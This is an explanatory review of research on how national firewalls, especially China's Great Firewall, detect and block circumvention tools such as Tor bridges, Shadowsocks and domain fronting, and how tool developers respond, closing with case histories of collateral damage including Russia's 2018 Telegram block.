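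Many VPN providers also sell "obfuscated" versions, which wrap OpenVPN in another layer to hide it. The system still identified 34 of 41 such configurations and 73% of their flows. As Lantern explains, OpenVPN sends a burst of equally sized acknowledgements during its opening exchange. If the wrapper turns each OpenVPN packet into one outer packet without random padding, the burst remains visible, and 16 of the 20 configurations that used an outer tunnel exposed it this way. Providers had also placed 34 of the 41 configurations within a few addresses of an ordinary OpenVPN server, so a censor could find them by probing nearby addresses.

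In 2024, Xue and other colleagues showed that a tunnel can also reveal the handshakes inside it. When a user opens an encrypted website through an encrypted proxy, the browser performs a TLS handshake with the site inside the tunnel. The handshake's messages have typical sizes and travel back and forth in a typical order, which random padding does not change. Their test removes the proxy's own handshake from the start of the flow and checks whether the remaining packets still look like the start of a TLS connection. In *CenShaper*, Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi (2026) ran an adapted version of the test on five popular proxy protocols and detected between 86% and 90% of flows at a false-positive rate of 1%.

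Timing can also reveal a proxy. A web server normally acknowledges a request and answers it soon afterwards. A proxy also acknowledges the request at once, but it must then forward the request to the real site and wait for the reply, so an observer between the user and the proxy sees a longer gap between acknowledgement and answer. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used gaps above 15 milliseconds as evidence of a proxy. A distance of 600 miles between the proxy and the site adds roughly that much delay.

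In the calibration data, about 5% of direct connections had a long gap, compared with about half of simulated proxy connections. One long gap therefore multiplies the odds of a proxy by about ten, and one short gap roughly halves them. The detector updates the odds as more packets arrive and corrects for dependence between gaps in the same flow.

Xue and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 102 million flows at an internet provider, treating all of those flows as innocent. For visits to globally popular sites, with the proxy looking up the sites' addresses, the detector caught 17% to 23% of proxied flows. The rate was low because many sites keep copies of their content in data centres close to the proxy, which shortens the gap. But a visit usually opens dozens of connections, and the detector flagged at least one in 71% to 83% of visits.

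However, the 1% false-positive rate is for a single flow. If an innocent visit opens 30 connections and the errors are independent, the detector will flag at least one connection in 26% of such visits. It helps the censor that these false alarms are scattered over many servers, while a proxy user's flows all go to one address.

This test does not depend on one tool's mistakes, because it uses a delay that nearly every such proxy causes. Its results were almost identical across nine of the ten proxy set-ups. The exception was obfs4, which adds random delays to disguise its traffic. These lengthened the gaps and made detection easier.

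### Combining many flows to the same server

These studies seldom included enough innocent traffic to reflect how rare circumvention is on a real network. Wails examined this problem with 54,355,226 background flows to about 600,000 destinations, recorded over two weeks in 2022 on a university's Wi-Fi network. Automated browsers on the same network generated the target flows by visiting popular sites through Tor, so both kinds of traffic passed through the same equipment.

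The first step was to rebuild a decision tree from the 2015 work of Wang and colleagues and train it to recognise obfs4. The tree had a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 3%. With equal numbers of obfs4 and innocent flows, its precision was 97%. With 1,000 innocent flows for each obfs4 flow, a base rate of about 0.1%, the tree would correctly flag 0.98 flows on average and wrongly flag 1,000 × 0.03 = 30, so its precision would be 0.98/30.98, or about 3%.

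False alarms were more common in the kind of traffic obfs4 is designed to blend in with. A version of the tree that used only measures of randomness wrongly flagged 6% of all innocent flows, but 19% of those using port numbers outside the 1,000 most common. Unusual programs produce much of this traffic, and blocking it could disrupt very important services that few people use.

A neural network that used the sizes and directions of packets caught nearly every obfs4 flow and cut the false-positive rate to 0.29%. But its precision was still only 26% at a base rate of 0.1%, and Wails expects real base rates to be lower.

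The solution was to judge servers instead of single flows. Tor bridges often keep the same address for a long time, so a censor can run the neural network on every flow to an address and record the share it flags. This share should settle near the network's false-positive rate for an ordinary server and near its recall for a bridge. After a minimum number of flows, the censor classifies the server as a bridge if the share is above the midpoint between the two rates.

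The required number of flows follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *α* the acceptable chance of error for each server, the censor should wait for at least

*m* = ln(4/*α*²) / (*r* − *f*)²

flows. In validation tests the network had a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. To keep the chance of error below one in a million, the censor needs 32 flows. Even a poor classifier, with a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%, would be good enough after 530.

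In the test, the method falsely flagged more than 1,000 servers after one flow, fewer than one on average after 30 flows, and none after 38. It also found all 15 bridges. The censor would need to store only two small counters per server, so the method would not require unusual equipment.

As with repeated flags on a student's essays, the errors have to be independent. A streaming server that starts every connection with random bytes would set off a simple randomness test every time. Email caused a similar problem in the timing study by Xue and colleagues, where one type of encrypted mail connection made up less than 1% of traffic but caused a third of all alarms. False alarms disappeared in the university test, which is good evidence that few of its servers consistently set off the neural network, but does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. The perfect recall is less certain, because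 Wails tested only 15 bridges and ran all of them for the experiment.

### Snowflake's short-lived proxies

Snowflake, another Tor transport, avoids giving the censor a fixed server to watch by using volunteers' web browsers as temporary proxies. A user's software contacts a matchmaking server, called the broker, through a large cloud service and receives the address of an available volunteer. It then exchanges data with that volunteer over WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls.

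A single Snowflake data flow was easier to recognise than an obfs4 flow. Wails's neural network caught nearly all Snowflake data flows with a false-positive rate of 0.006%, partly because they lasted much longer than typical flows of the same basic type. Precision was 95% at a base rate of 0.1%, but would be less than 2% at a base rate of one in a million. Snowflake's connections to the broker were much harder to detect because they are genuine encrypted web connections, which are very common on the network. To catch 98% of them, the neural network had to flag 18% of innocent flows.

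To improve precision, the censor would want to collect about 30 flows to each suspected address. But a Snowflake volunteer may close the browser running the proxy before that many flows have passed, and the next user may get a different volunteer. Blocking a correctly identified address gains the censor little if the proxy is already gone. The censor could instead collect evidence about the user, whose address may change less often, but the user's ordinary browsing would dilute the signal. Wails inferred this from Snowflake's design and did not run the server-level test on it, so the protection provided by short proxy lifetimes has not been measured.

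### Shaping traffic to resemble a chosen server

Another defence is to change packet sizes and timing. Random changes don't help much, because they make a flow look unlike ordinary traffic. Copying average web traffic also has a weakness, because few servers resemble the average. Hussain and colleagues analyzed about 12 million TLS connections at an American internet provider. For the typical server, a simple test could distinguish its flows from general traffic with 90% accuracy. However, servers of the same online service behaved similarly, and their patterns changed little over three days.

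CenShaper, the system built from these findings, makes each proxy imitate a different real server. A shared model learns the general structure of TLS traffic from 8,000 recorded flows, then adapts to the chosen server using 160 of that server's flows. For each new connection, the model generates a schedule with the direction, size and delay of the first 20 data packets. The user's software and the proxy then pad, split and delay their packets to match it. Both compute the same schedule from a secret they already share after the TLS handshake, so they don't need extra messages that could become a fingerprint.

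CenShaper combines the two methods from the debate over mimicry. It runs real TLS, as Houmansadr and colleagues recommended, and imitates only the pattern of the packets. It cut the recall of the test for handshakes inside proxies from 86–90% to about 3%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A flag from that test then multiplies the odds that a connection is a proxy by only about three.

Hussain and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on CenShaper's output. Its recall depended on how much the censor already knew:

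| Shaped traffic in the classifier's training data | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---:|
| Imitations of the same server | 77% |
| Imitations of other servers run by the same service | 42% |
| Imitations of other services only | 8.2% |

A censor that discovers one proxy therefore learns little about proxies that imitate other services. But the system's operators have to keep the list of imitated servers as secret as the proxies' addresses. If a censor obtains the list, it can generate its own training examples, much as it could collect Tor's bridges by posing as a user.

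Shaping should also make it harder for a censor to accumulate evidence about a server. By Wails's formula, a censor whose test has a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1% needs 39 flows to reduce the error to one in a million. If recall falls to 3%, the censor needs more than 70,000. Even that many may not be enough, since the test could flag many innocent servers just as often. Shaping's effect on accumulated evidence remains a prediction, because Hussain and colleagues tested only single flows from proxies.

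A censor could look for other weaknesses. It might suspect a flow that resembles a well-known video service but goes to an unrelated address, although it would need up-to-date examples from many services to notice one. CenShaper also stops shaping after 20 data packets. Its prototype took about 11 milliseconds to send its first TLS message, compared with about 1 millisecond for the ordinary proxy software, though the developers say they can fix this delay. The classifier tests measured delays before the packets entered the network, and the main evaluation did not include the test that compares acknowledgements with answers.

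### Limits of laboratory traffic

The innocent traffic in all these studies came from American internet providers or from universities. Winter objected that the 2015 study's recordings might not include a country's most popular sites and applications, and that a country's traffic should contain more file sharing than a campus's. Dyer (2015), a co-author of the study, confirmed in the mailing-list thread *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* that some of the data was already five years old. Researchers can rarely share such recordings because they reveal what people do online, which makes it hard for others to repeat a test on the same traffic.

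The target traffic is also artificial. Automated browsers open popular pages one after another, usually from a few machines with good connections. Real users may stream videos, keep chat programs running or lose their connection. Wang and colleagues trained decision trees on traffic from a campus network. The trees' average recall fell from 99% on that network to 88% on a home network, even with the same operating system.

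A laboratory test also holds both sides' methods fixed, although in practice either side can change them. Wails hand-tuned a decision tree to the exact packet sizes and randomness of obfs4. The tuned tree tolerated a base rate about a thousand times lower than the original tree did, but its recall fell to 47%. Wails then designed obfs⋆, a variant of obfs4 that gives each bridge its own packet sizes and degree of randomness, and the hand-tuned tree caught none of it. But after training on obfs⋆, the neural network caught practically all of it with a false-positive rate of 0.07%, lower than its rate for the original obfs4.

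## Measurements of national firewalls at work

Laboratory tests show what a censor could detect, but the rules of a working national firewall are secret. Researchers infer them by *black-box measurement*, in which they send crafted traffic across the border, change one feature at a time and record which connections fail. They control a machine on each side, so if a packet leaves one and never reaches the other, something in between must have dropped it. They also run a control server that their clients never contact, to measure the stray scans that every machine on the internet receives.

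### Active probing in practice

Ensafi and colleagues studied active probing in 2014 and 2015 by placing six Tor clients on two Chinese networks, the commercial provider Unicom and the academic network CERNET. Each client had its own private bridge in Amazon's cloud and tried to connect to it every 5 to 15 minutes. The table shows how often the clients succeeded.

| Protocol | Unicom | CERNET |
|---|---:|---:|
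| Ordinary Tor | 2% | 12% |
| obfs2 | 89% | 98% |
| obfs3 | 86% | 98% |

The firewall stopped nearly all ordinary Tor connections but surprisingly few of the disguised ones, given that it had been probing for both obfs2 and obfs3 since 2013. A censor may therefore have a working detector and still block little with it.

To measure how quickly the firewall sent probes, the researchers made a server in France look like about 600 bridges by accepting Tor connections on that many ports. They connected to each port from China. The median wait for a probe was about half a second, whereas in 2011 the firewall sent probes in batches every 15 minutes.

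Ensafi and colleagues counted 16,083 prober addresses across all their data. In one server's logs, 95% of the addresses appeared only once. But the probes carried timestamps from the sending machine's internal clock, and these formed only a few continuous sequences, so a small number of machines or programs must have been using all the addresses.

The probers could be recognised too, because they offered only versions of the Tor protocol that newer ones had replaced in 2011. When the researchers changed a bridge to ignore such offers, the firewall still probed it but did not block it. Tor could not adopt this defence everywhere, because some real users still had old software. A detector that poses as a user, like a tool that imitates Skype, has to keep up with the software it copies.

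### How long known bridges stay open

Tor Browser, the program most people use to access Tor, comes with a list of default bridges that anyone can read, so a censor could block them on the day of release without having to detect them. For *Detecting Censor Detection*, Fifield, Tsai and Zhong (2017) tried to reach these bridges every 20 minutes for about a year to see how soon censors blocked them.

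In China, the first six batches of new bridges stayed unblocked for 7, 2, 18, 10, 35 and 6 days after their public release. The firewall usually blocked a whole batch within the same 20 minutes, always on a weekday between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. Beijing time, which suggests that a person had to approve or enter the addresses. In the sixth batch, the firewall missed one bridge that was offline that day and another that was working. Fifield and colleagues infer that the censors ran the browser and noted which addresses it contacted, instead of reading the list of bridges.

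The firewall at first blocked only one port on each bridge, so operators could reopen a bridge by moving it to another port at the same address. In October 2016 the firewall began blocking entire addresses. It also started blocking bridges before their release, soon after their addresses appeared in Tor's public source code. To find out whether a person or a program was reading the code, the researchers added two bridges and marked one as a comment, which software ignores but a human reader would notice. The firewall blocked the other bridge within weeks but did not block the commented one until the developers removed the mark, so a program was probably reading the code.

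The firewall could act quickly before October 2016, so its delays in that period had some other cause. VPN Gate, a volunteer-run circumvention service, opened in March 2013 and soon had more than 5,000 users in China. The firewall blocked its website and central directory within three days, according to a 2016 survey by Tschantz and colleagues. It then began copying the service's server list automatically. The operators mixed unrelated addresses into the list so that a censor who copied it would block those too. About six days later, the firewall started checking that each server belonged to VPN Gate before blocking it.

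### Shadowsocks and two-stage detection

Shadowsocks, a proxy protocol especially popular in China, encrypts every byte it sends, so like obfs4 it has no readable handshake. Users had reported occasional blocking since 2017, and the reports multiplied in 2019. Alice, Bob and colleagues (*How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*, 2020) connected to their own servers across the border and recorded 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses. A control server that they never connected to received none, so the firewall was reacting to connections rather than scanning the internet at random.

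To find what triggered the firewall's probes, the researchers replaced Shadowsocks with a program that sent one packet of made-up data to a server that never answered. That one packet was enough to trigger them. Nearly all the packets that the firewall later copied in its probes were between 160 and 700 bytes long. The firewall was also more likely to copy packets with high *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the byte values are spread, with a maximum of 8 bits per byte. It was almost four times as likely to copy a packet with an entropy of 7.2 as one with 3.0.

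The firewall used this lightweight passive test only to choose which servers to probe. Some probes repeated a real client's first packet, either exactly or with a few bytes changed. A server without protection against such replays would treat the copy as a genuine request and send back data.

Other probes contained random bytes, and the way a server rejected them could expose it. Some older versions of Shadowsocks waited for more data after receiving 8 bytes but cut the connection after 9. The firewall sent probes of 7, 8 and 9 bytes, and used similar groups of lengths around other such thresholds.

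The firewall also probed in stages. After 310 hours, Alice and colleagues set their silent server to answer probes with random data, and it soon began to receive replays with different alterations. The firewall evidently sent these further probes only to servers that had answered the earlier ones.

More than half of the first replays arrived within a minute, but one came after 570 hours, or almost 24 days. Such delays favour the censor because it needs to store only a few packets, while a server that rejects every replay has to keep a record of every connection it has ever accepted. Adding a timestamp to each connection shifts the advantage to the server, which can then reject old connections and delete its records of them.

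Despite this probing, the firewall blocked only three of the researchers' servers. All three ran less common versions of Shadowsocks, so the probes may not have worked against the others. Alice and colleagues also think the firewall may compile a list of suspected servers and a person may decide when to block them, which would explain why users report more blocking at politically sensitive times.

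A preliminary report by Anonymous, Anonymous and colleagues (2019), also titled *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks*, described the replay attack. The popular Shadowsocks-based program Outline added protection against replays two months later, in February 2020. In July its developers made the length of the first packet variable. By September they reported that the firewall was still probing their servers intensively but had not blocked any since these changes.

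### Blocking whatever looks random

That success lasted until 6 November 2021, when users in China reported that their Shadowsocks servers had stopped working. Eight days later, Anonymous, Bock and colleagues confirmed that the firewall could now block random-looking traffic in real time. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out the firewall's rules by sending made-up packets from Beijing to servers in San Francisco, and reported them in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023).

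When the firewall blocked a connection, it dropped everything the client sent to the same port on the same server for up to three minutes, so the researchers could recognise a block when five follow-up connections failed in a row. But the firewall blocked only 26.3% of suspicious connections, so they sent each packet up to 25 times. The chance that a packet the firewall was meant to block would get through all 25 times is 0.737²⁵, or about 0.05%.

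In one experiment, the researchers sent packets that each repeated a single byte 100 times, and tried all 256 possible bytes. A byte consists of eight bits, each a one or a zero. Of the 70 bytes with exactly four ones, 40 triggered blocking, and no other bytes did. The remaining 30 were all codes for printable characters (English letters, digits, punctuation marks and the space). The firewall therefore seemed to block packets whose bytes had four ones, but exempt readable text.

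Further experiments established the exact limits. The firewall let a connection continue if the client's first data packet met any one of these conditions:

1. The average number of ones per byte is at most 3.4 or at least 4.6.
2. The first six bytes are all printable characters.
3. More than half of the bytes are printable characters.
4. More than 20 printable characters appear in a row.
5. The packet starts like TLS or like HTTP, the protocol for unencrypted web pages.

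Any other packet could trigger a block. The next table applies the bit count to six random bytes and to the first six bytes of a TLS connection, both from examples by Wu and colleagues. The real test covers the whole packet.

| | Bytes in binary | Ones | Average per byte |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 01001001 11111010 11100011 10010001 01011100 10000011 | 24 | 4.0 |
| TLS | 00010110 00000011 00000001 00000000 10100101 00000001 | 11 | 1.8 |

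The random bytes fall within the blocked range, while the TLS bytes are far below it. Ordinary packets often contain small numbers and padding, which are mostly zero bits. Chrome's opening packet averaged 1.56 one bits per byte.

Random data rarely passes the bit-count test by chance. In a packet of 200 random bytes, the average number of 1 bits per byte has a standard deviation of 0.1, so both limits lie six standard deviations from the expected value of 4, and only about two packets in a billion would pass. With 50 bytes, about 0.3% would. A random 200-byte packet is more likely to pass because its first six bytes all happen to be printable, which occurs about once in 380 packets.

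These rules describe the traffic to allow and leave everything else open to blocking, like an allowlist with very broad entries. This takes less work than defining the traffic to block, because a protocol such as obfs4 has no fixed pattern to search for and the censor would have to study every new tool. With these rules, the censor can block a new random-looking protocol from its first day. Familiar traffic is easy to recognise. In a test on university traffic, the first few bytes identified 89% of connections as TLS. The remaining rules only count bits or characters in one packet.

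The disadvantage is that innocent protocols the censor has never considered are also subject to blocking. The firewall did not even exempt Chinese text. Wu and colleagues sent short strings of Chinese characters in two common encodings, and it blocked all of them.

### False alarms and limits on the blocking

To estimate how much ordinary traffic the firewall blocks by mistake, Wu and colleagues applied the blocking rules they had inferred to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them. Most of these were probably not proxy traffic. Fully encrypted proxies would start almost every connection with different bytes, but one six-byte opening occurred 479,000 times.

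The researchers also used this traffic to check the rules. They took all 442,928 different six-byte openings that the rules would have blocked, added the same random bytes to each, and sent them through the real firewall. The firewall blocked all but one, which led them to a TLS exemption they had missed. The test is good evidence for rules about how a packet starts, but it could not have revealed an exemption that depends on later bytes, because the researchers had replaced those bytes.

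A false-positive rate of 0.6% would be too high to apply the rules to all traffic. If one connection in 1,000 were circumvention and the rules caught every one, only about 14% of flagged connections would be circumvention. The firewall therefore applied the rules only to certain addresses. In a scan of 5.5 million addresses outside China, 98% were unaffected. The affected ones belonged to companies that rent out servers, such as Alibaba's American branch and DigitalOcean, where many people run proxies. Large networks that mainly deliver other companies' web pages, such as Akamai and Cloudflare, were mostly unaffected.

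Choosing addresses where proxies are common raises the base rate. If one in 20 connections to these addresses were circumvention, the same rules would have a precision of 90%. The true base rate is unknown, but precision depends as much on the choice of addresses as on the test.

The firewall also acted on only about a quarter of the suspicious connections to these addresses. Wu and colleagues suggest that this saves computing power and reduces collateral damage. Such sampling removes correct and false alarms in equal proportion, so it doesn't improve precision. But it spares most innocent users who connect only once. A proxy user, who opens many connections, has a 95% chance of being blocked within ten, and so does an innocent program that keeps reconnecting with the same unusual opening.

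The firewall also continued active probing, but in more than 99% of tests it blocked the connection without probing the server first. Wu and colleagues believe the firewall came to rely on passive detection, which produces more false alarms than probing, partly because Shadowsocks and similar tools had become resistant to probes.

### The countermeasures and the end of the blocking

On 13 January 2022, the researchers privately told developers of circumvention tools about the simple countermeasure of starting each connection with a few bytes that satisfy one of the exemptions. Three developers had added it by the next day. In October the researchers released a modified version of Shadowsocks that used a more thorough method. It adds enough ones or zeros to move the average out of the blocked range, then shuffles all the bits in an order that only the client and server can reconstruct. This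 lengthens a packet by at most about 18%.

Wu and colleagues pointed out at the time that the firewall could easily defeat the prefix by skipping the first few bytes and testing the rest. Yet the countermeasure still worked in February 2023, more than a year after its adoption. A censor may leave a flaw open for a long time even when it could fix it.

The blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, according to Wu and colleagues' slides for a later talk. It had begun two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee and ended two days after the session of parliament that re-elected Xi Jinping as president. The dates suggest a political reason, but the countermeasures may also have made the system less useful. In October 2022, the firewall had also started another wave of blocking, aimed at tools that use TLS.

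### Research and practice compared

By 2016, researchers had proposed many ways to detect and disguise circumvention, but few had checked what censors did. Tschantz and colleagues compared the 55 tools and evaluations in their survey with the behaviour of real censors. They found 31 measurement studies of censorship, but only four examined the blocking of circumvention tools, so they also searched 747 posts on Tor's blog and 13,337 reports in its bug tracker for accounts of blocking. They found three mismatches between the surveyed work and what censors did.

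Real censors targeted how users found and connected to a proxy, by copying lists of proxy addresses or looking for odd details in the handshake. Researchers paid more attention to later traffic, such as the distribution of packet sizes over a long session. The handshake is easier to target because it comes first and looks much the same for every user, while later traffic depends on what the user is doing.

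Censors also preferred passive tests that needed few resources, sometimes followed by active probes. Researchers often studied complex statistical analysis or attacks that alter passing traffic, which a firewall would have to carry out at the full speed of the network. Five of the 37 detection methods in the papers required altering traffic, but none of the documented attacks by real censors did.

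The remaining mismatch is in how tests fail when a busy monitor misses a packet. If the censor is looking for a packet that identifies Tor, missing it means failing to block a Tor user. If the censor is looking for fake Skype calls that lack a control message, missing that message makes a genuine call look fake. Censors chose tests that fail by letting traffic through, while many tests in the literature could fail by blocking innocent users.

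The studies of 2020 and 2023 agree with these findings. The firewall judged Shadowsocks by the first data packet, used simple measurements and probably let a connection through if it missed that packet. But the survey relied heavily on Tor, which publishes its bug reports, and it lists the detection method as unknown for several incidents, some of which could have involved a subtle statistical test. The survey is better evidence of censors' usual methods than of the limits of their abilities.

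### How long each side takes to respond

The table lists some moves and countermoves, using dates from Tschantz and colleagues, Fifield and colleagues, Alice and colleagues and Wu and colleagues.

| Move | Countermove | Time between |
|---|---|---:|
| September 2011: Tor changes the certificate lifetime by which Iran recognised it | March 2013: Iran recognises the new lifetime | 18 months |
| March 2013: VPN Gate opens | March 2013: the Great Firewall blocks its directory | 3 days |
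| December 2015 to September 2016: Tor Browser adds six batches of bridges | The Great Firewall blocks most of each batch | 2 to 35 days |
| May 2019: the Great Firewall starts probing Shadowsocks servers | February 2020: Outline adds protection against replays | 9 months |
| September 2020: probe-resistant tools stay unblocked | November 2021: the Great Firewall blocks random-looking traffic | 14 months |
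| November 2021: the Great Firewall blocks random-looking traffic | January 2022: three developers add the prefix | 10 weeks |
| January 2022: three developers add the prefix | None by February 2023 | Over 12 months |

Censors took days or weeks to respond when they could copy addresses from a public source, and more than a year when they needed a new way to recognise traffic. The tool developers spent most of their time finding out what had changed. For the prefix, working out the rules and a countermeasure took about ten weeks, and programming the countermeasure took about a day. These intervals are only examples, because nobody has a record of the moves that went unnoticed, and a censor may hold back a finished detector until a political event.

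### What outside measurements miss

A black-box test shows how a firewall treats particular traffic from one place at one time. Wu and colleagues ran all their Chinese machines in Beijing data centres and found no differences between them. But other parts of China may have additional filters, so a tool that works from Beijing could fail in another province. Lantern's *China (Great Firewall)*, an index of research on the firewall, includes *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025), a study of emerging regional censorship.

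Findings also go out of date. In 2022, the rules against random-looking traffic applied only to TCP, not to UDP, the newer of the two main protocols for sending data over the internet. Web browsers increasingly use QUIC, which runs over UDP. Lantern's index also lists a 2025 study of how the Great Firewall blocks QUIC connections based on the name of the requested site. QUIC encrypts that name, so the firewall has to decrypt a connection's first packet before it can check the name against its blocklist. It can do this because any observer can work out the key from the packet.

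The choice of test can also hide a block. Fifield and colleagues mostly checked whether a bridge would accept a connection. In Kazakhstan the connection succeeded, but the censor disrupted the Tor traffic that followed, so they had to run complete Tor sessions to discover the blocking. Black-box tests reveal even less about a firewall that records suspects without blocking them, because researchers see only a working connection.

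Users can't tell from a failed connection alone who caused it, because a cut line and a filtered handshake can both look like a server that doesn't answer. In April 2026, many Chinese resellers of proxy access lost service. Blog posts summarised by Lantern attribute this mainly to government notices and orders to cut leased lines, not to new traffic analysis. That month, the commercial service LetsVPN left the Chinese market after 20 days of failed repairs, which a blogger blamed on a recognisable handshake.

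Leaked documents can fill some of these gaps. In 2025, internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells filtering equipment, became public. According to Lantern, the files confirm that Geedge's system supports a "zig-zag" attack. The censor starts from a known proxy, notes which users connect to it, watches where else those users connect to find other proxies, and uses any new proxies to find more users.

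Lantern also summarises a model of this attack. In the model, a censor whose classifier had 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate eventually found nearly all proxies with fixed addresses, but also blocked about half of the innocent servers. With short-lived proxies like Snowflake's, more than 95% of users could still connect after 360 rounds, because the proxies disappeared before the censor could use them to find others.

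## Case histories of blocking and its collateral damage

A black-box test shows which connections a firewall blocks, but not how much harm a government will accept to block them. The evidence for that comes from cases where blocking a tool also broke something else.

### How domain fronting worked

*Domain fronting* disguises a request for a blocked site as a visit to a site that the censor wants to keep open. It relies on a *content delivery network* (CDN), a company whose servers deliver web pages for many customers. Suppose that allowed.example is a popular shop, forbidden.example is a proxy, and both use the same CDN. Fifield, Lan and colleagues, in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (2015), explain how a request reaches the proxy:

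1. The user's software looks up the address of allowed.example. The censor can read this name.
2. The software connects to that address, which belongs to the CDN, and starts a TLS handshake. Its opening message names allowed.example again, still unencrypted.
3. The CDN's server answers with a certificate for allowed.example, and both sides switch to encryption.
4. The software sends its web request. One line of it, the Host header, names forbidden.example, but the censor can no longer read it.
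5. The server decrypts the request, reads the Host header and forwards the request to forbidden.example. The proxy's reply returns the same way.

The request has to name a site twice because a server that handles many sites must choose which certificate to use before encryption starts and which page to send afterwards. Many CDNs did not check that the two names matched. The shop receives none of the traffic and need not know about it, while the proxy's operator pays the CDN like any other customer.

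Tor's version, meek, became part of the standard Tor Browser in October 2014 and ran on cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A censor that learns an ordinary bridge's address can block it, but a censor that knew a meek proxy's address still had to either allow the traffic or block the front domain for everyone.

This protection was expensive. Most of the cloud services charged 10 to 20 cents per gigabyte, so meek's bills grew with its popularity. The table adds up the figures from Fifield and colleagues for all three clouds. Microsoft's share is an estimate because a research grant covered it.

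| Month | Data carried | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2014 | 1,064 GB | $202 |
| January 2015 | 6,030 GB | $1,201 |
| April 2015 | 11,517 GB | $1,881 |

In 2016 meek cost $26,140 and had about 10,000 users at any one time, according to Fifield, its main developer. Google contributed $500 a month, but by February 2015 the bill for Google's cloud alone exceeded that. That May the operators began to slow the service so that fewer people would use it.

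Attackers could also drive up the bills of anti-censorship groups. In March 2015, a flood of traffic to the Amazon-hosted sites of one such group, GreatFire, cost it tens of thousands of dollars in bandwidth charges. Fifield and colleagues report that the available evidence pointed to an attack system in China.

### How censors responded to fronting

In June 2014, four months before meek's full release, the Great Firewall blocked every Google service. Fifield had believed that no censor could sustain such a block for long, but later wrote, "that belief was wrong". Meek was still a prototype, and Fifield thinks the block was more likely a response to Google's decision to encrypt web searches, which would have defeated the firewall's keyword filter. The block also ended fronting through Google in China. Chinese users of Google's services lost the most, although domestic replacements reduced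 the harm to the country.

The firewall's operators were more cautious with Microsoft. On 29 January 2016, they blocked the address of one of Microsoft's CDN servers, which made thousands of unrelated site names unreachable. The block ended about four days later because the server moved to the next address in sequence. The operators could easily have blocked the new address too, but they didn't.

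Makers of commercial firewalls found a way to block meek with less damage. Meek sent its requests through a real copy of Firefox to give them a browser's TLS fingerprint. In May 2016, a Tor user reported that a Cyberoam firewall blocked any connection that had this fingerprint and also named one of meek's three front domains. The Firefox version was a year old by then and made up only 0.38% of desktop browsers. The front domains were common in innocent traffic, but only people still using that version of Firefox lost access to them.

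### How Google and Amazon ended it

Google had already suspended meek's cloud account in May 2016 for violating its terms of service. Fifield later learned that a hacking group known as Cozy Bear or APT29 had been using meek to hide its traffic. Google did not answer requests for an explanation.

Fronting survived elsewhere, including in the encrypted messenger Signal. Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had blocked direct access to Signal, so its developers fronted through Google. These governments could have stopped this only by blocking google.com, and none of them did for about 18 months, according to *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), a post on Signal's website. The method never worked in Iran, because Google refused Iranian requests to the cloud service Signal used, citing American sanctions.

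In early 2018 several policy organisations pressed Google to change this position. According to moxie0, this made Google's leadership more aware of fronting and led to a debate about whether the company wanted to provide cover for sites that whole countries wished to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that it would end fronting. CircleID's *Google Ends Domain-Fronting Feature Used by Censorship Tools* (2018) reprints Google's public explanation that fronting had never been a supported feature, had worked because of "a quirk of our software stack" and had stopped with a planned update. Both accounts could be true, since a company can plan an update for reasons it doesn't publish, but moxie0 was describing Google's discussions from outside the company.

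Signal's developers switched to Amazon's CDN and used Souq.com, a shopping site Amazon owned, as a front. Because Signal's code is public, the change attracted attention online, and Amazon threatened to suspend the account immediately. Around the same time, AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* (2018) announced that Amazon would check whether the customer named in the handshake was also the one receiving the request. It pointed out that malware used fronting too, and that no customer wants a stranger to use its domain.

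The harm fell on the users of these tools. *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web*, a Tor Project statement, cites a count of about a dozen human-rights tools that had relied on Google. As moxie0 put it, the governments that had blocked Signal "didn't have to do anything but wait". Tor moved meek to Microsoft's cloud and expected to lose that soon too. *Domain Fronting*, an undated post on a personal blog, dates Microsoft's ban to January 2024. If that is right, the ban came much later than Tor expected.

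Fronting's protection depended on companies that gained little from providing it. Censors did not want to lose access to Google, but this helped Signal only while Google was willing to carry Signal's traffic. Fifield and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a censor could press a cloud provider to drop such customers. The circumvention company Psiphon, which had used fronting since 2014, later described it as an unsupported loophole. Psiphon's *Why You Don’t Need Google’s Domain Fronting* (2018) argued that restrictions were inevitable once the practice became popular.

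### Russia's block of Telegram in 2018

On 13 April 2018, a Russian court ordered a ban on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security services access to encrypted messages. Telegram had close to 10 million users in Russia. When the regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking the app on 16 April, Telegram moved its traffic to new addresses on Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and Roskomnadzor blocked whole ranges of addresses to keep up.

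Counts of the blocked addresses vary by day and source. Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018) reported 18 blocked subnetworks with more than 15 million addresses on 18 April. bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018) reported close to 20 million addresses on 20 April. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) put the figure at almost 18 million by 26 April and reported that the blocks had disrupted hundreds of unrelated services.

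Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) describes the effects in Moscow. People couldn't search with Google, check in for flights or buy train tickets. Some bank transfers failed, some cash machines had problems, and a grocery chain couldn't process its discount cards. These are one resident's observations and reports from acquaintances, so they show the variety of the damage but not how many people it affected. Telegram itself kept working, and on 22 April it sent millions of users a message asking them to throw paper planes that evening in support of internet freedom.

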